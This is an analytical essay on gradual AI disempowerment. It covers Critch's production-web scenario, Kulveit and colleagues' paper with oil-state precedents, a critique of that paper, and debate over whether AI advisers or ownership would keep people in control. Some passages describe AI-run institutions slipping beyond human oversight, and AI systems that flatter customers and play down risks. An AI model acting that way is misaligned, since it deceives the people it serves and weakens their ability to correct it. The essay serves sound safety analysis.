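Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a hypothetical future in which companies automate their management, then their engineering, and increasingly trade with each other. Critch, an AI researcher, calls this network the production web. It sells people cheap goods for years, which makes it hard to argue in court that it harms anyone. By the time people realise that it is using up the farmland, water and air they need, it is too well defended to stop.

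Critch then changed the details, but the story always ended the same way. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up with the automated companies, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or AI systems carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up.

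In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because firms that automate slowly lose business to those that automate quickly. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explained that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, is a better guide to such outcomes than the choices of particular firms. Shutting down one dangerous company would then achieve little, because another would take its place. Critch wanted researchers to look for ways to reduce competitive pressure as well as ways to make each AI system safe.

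This is the most useful addition to the scenario, but the stories do not show that the process is robust. Critch wrote all of them and could have written one in which regulators succeed. A better test would be to change the order of events in a simulation, or compare industries that automated under different rules, and see whether the outcome stays the same. Critch acknowledged that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects probably differ between industries.

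### What oil states show

No society has yet been able to do without human work, so Kulveit and colleagues rely on partial precedents. The closest is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. People who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. By contrast, South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, and Kulveit and colleagues consider this a substantial reason why both became democracies within about two generations.

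The comparison with oil states is reasonable, since a government that taxed a few AI companies would also have a large income that did not depend on most citizens. But oil states have turned out very differently from each other. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one. It kept taxing its citizens and saved much of the oil money in a fund. Oil may therefore do more to keep unaccountable rulers in power than to destroy established democracies.

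People can also lose influence without losing income. Citizens of Qatar have little say in how the country is run, but the state provides them with healthcare, education and often a job. This looks like relative disempowerment, and it gives little reason to expect absolute disempowerment.

Qatar's economy still needs workers, most of whom are migrants with few political rights. Slave economies needed their workers even more. So being needed does not give people influence unless they can also organise, leave or refuse to work. This weakens the claim that institutions serve the people they depend on, but the scenario is no less worrying, because people gain nothing by refusing to do work that nobody needs.

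No oil state has replaced its soldiers and officials with machines, either. The evidence therefore supports only one part of the argument, that governments can listen less to citizens whose taxes they don't need. It is little help in predicting what a government would do if it didn't need its citizens for anything.

### If people still own everything

The best criticism of the paper is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay from August 2025. It accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax most of the money and give it to people.

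Suppose that 100 people have a total income of 100. Wages make up 60 and are shared equally among all of them, while the other 40 goes to the ten people who own the capital. Each owner receives 4.6 and everyone else receives 0.6. Now suppose that AI does all the work and total income rises to 1,000. Each owner receives 100, and the other ninety people receive nothing. A 20% tax, shared equally among all 100 people, would give each of them 2, more than three times the old wage. But the ninety could no longer strike to demand that tax, because they would have no jobs.

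In this example, people as a group still receive all the income, though most depend on the generosity of the rest. The essay therefore predicts that power will end up with a few people rather than with AI. Its rough guess is that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each ten times more likely than a world where developers have solved the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, but everyone loses power anyway.

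One of the paper's authors has replied that owning something is different from controlling it. He has little idea what the companies he owns shares in do, and suspects that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. Critics answer that shareholders still get paid. That is a good answer for today's companies because auditors, courts and rival managers can find out when something is wrong. It would be weaker if AI did all of those jobs and nobody could check its work.

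The author also expects the refusal to give AI systems property rights to be the most important safeguard and the first to weaken. If AI systems could own capital, they could save and invest, and people's share of wealth might shrink. Competition does not obviously push society to grant these rights, since an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. But if many people become attached to AI companions, sympathy might lead society to grant the rights.

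Ownership has failed to protect a ruling group before. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. In a comment on Kulveit's post about the paper, Matthew Barnett used the same example to argue that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might not be bad, since people don't generally regard the aristocracy's decline as a bad thing. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed much the same laws and the same food, air and water. It is less clear that AI-run institutions would protect things that only people need.

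There is also a disagreement about values. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI systems that share people's aims could make much better decisions than people, and compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think losing the ability to direct the future would be an enormous loss even if everyone lived well.

### Could AI advisers prevent it?

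People who were losing power could ask an AI what was happening and what to do about it. An honest and capable AI would warn them, and leaders who wanted to stay in power would have a strong reason to listen. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, which should make it easier for them to agree on limits.

Defenders of the paper reply with a thought experiment in which two groups each have an AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and group B does the same but adds that people must stay in charge. The defenders expect group A to win and its people to lose control. Critics ask why group B could not survive in second place, and why group A's people would not tell their AI to reserve the gains for them.

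Much depends on how far human control slows economic growth. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that keeps people in charge grows by 4% a year while the other grows by 5%. After 50 years, the slower country still has 38% of their combined output. If the other country grows by 14% a year, the slower one has only 1%. Neither side of the debate has measured this slowdown. It would probably be large in financial trading, where programs act faster than people can follow, and small in deciding where to build a hospital.

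Good advice also doesn't help people who ignore it. Hugo Chávez could have consulted some of the world's best economists before imposing price controls on Venezuela. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* builds a stronger version of the scenario on a similar problem. About twenty AI companies compete for customers, who mostly prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Truthful systems are available, but few people choose them. People come to believe that it is right to give AI more freedom and resources, because that belief justifies what they are already doing.

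This version needs AI that is safe enough not to seize power but not good enough to represent people well. According to the essay, this situation probably wouldn't last, because developers could set millions of AI systems to work on improving how AI represents people. But developers would have to want to do this, and in this version their customers don't want them to. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that act for people, so they agree with their critics that good advisers would help, but they are less confident that such advisers would survive competition.

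Another objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but people have understood climate change for decades and have only partly dealt with it. In *What failure looks like*, people also get richer for a while, so even experts disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

Competition has never removed people's influence altogether, despite centuries of wars and ruthless business. Kulveit and colleagues reply that every past system relied on people and eventually collapsed if it failed to support their basic needs. The past may therefore be a poor guide, but for the same reason history cannot confirm the last steps of their argument, which depend on AI becoming able to do nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption.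 If progress stalled while important jobs still needed people, those people would keep some bargaining power.

### How to tell whether it is happening

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track labour's share of income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how well elections and other democratic processes still influence policy. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries would gain so much by avoiding them.

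A fall in labour's share of income would support only the first step of the argument, because the same fall could occur whether power was moving to AI systems or to the people who own them. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know who can overrule an AI system's decisions, how often they do, and whether the system's owners can still replace it.
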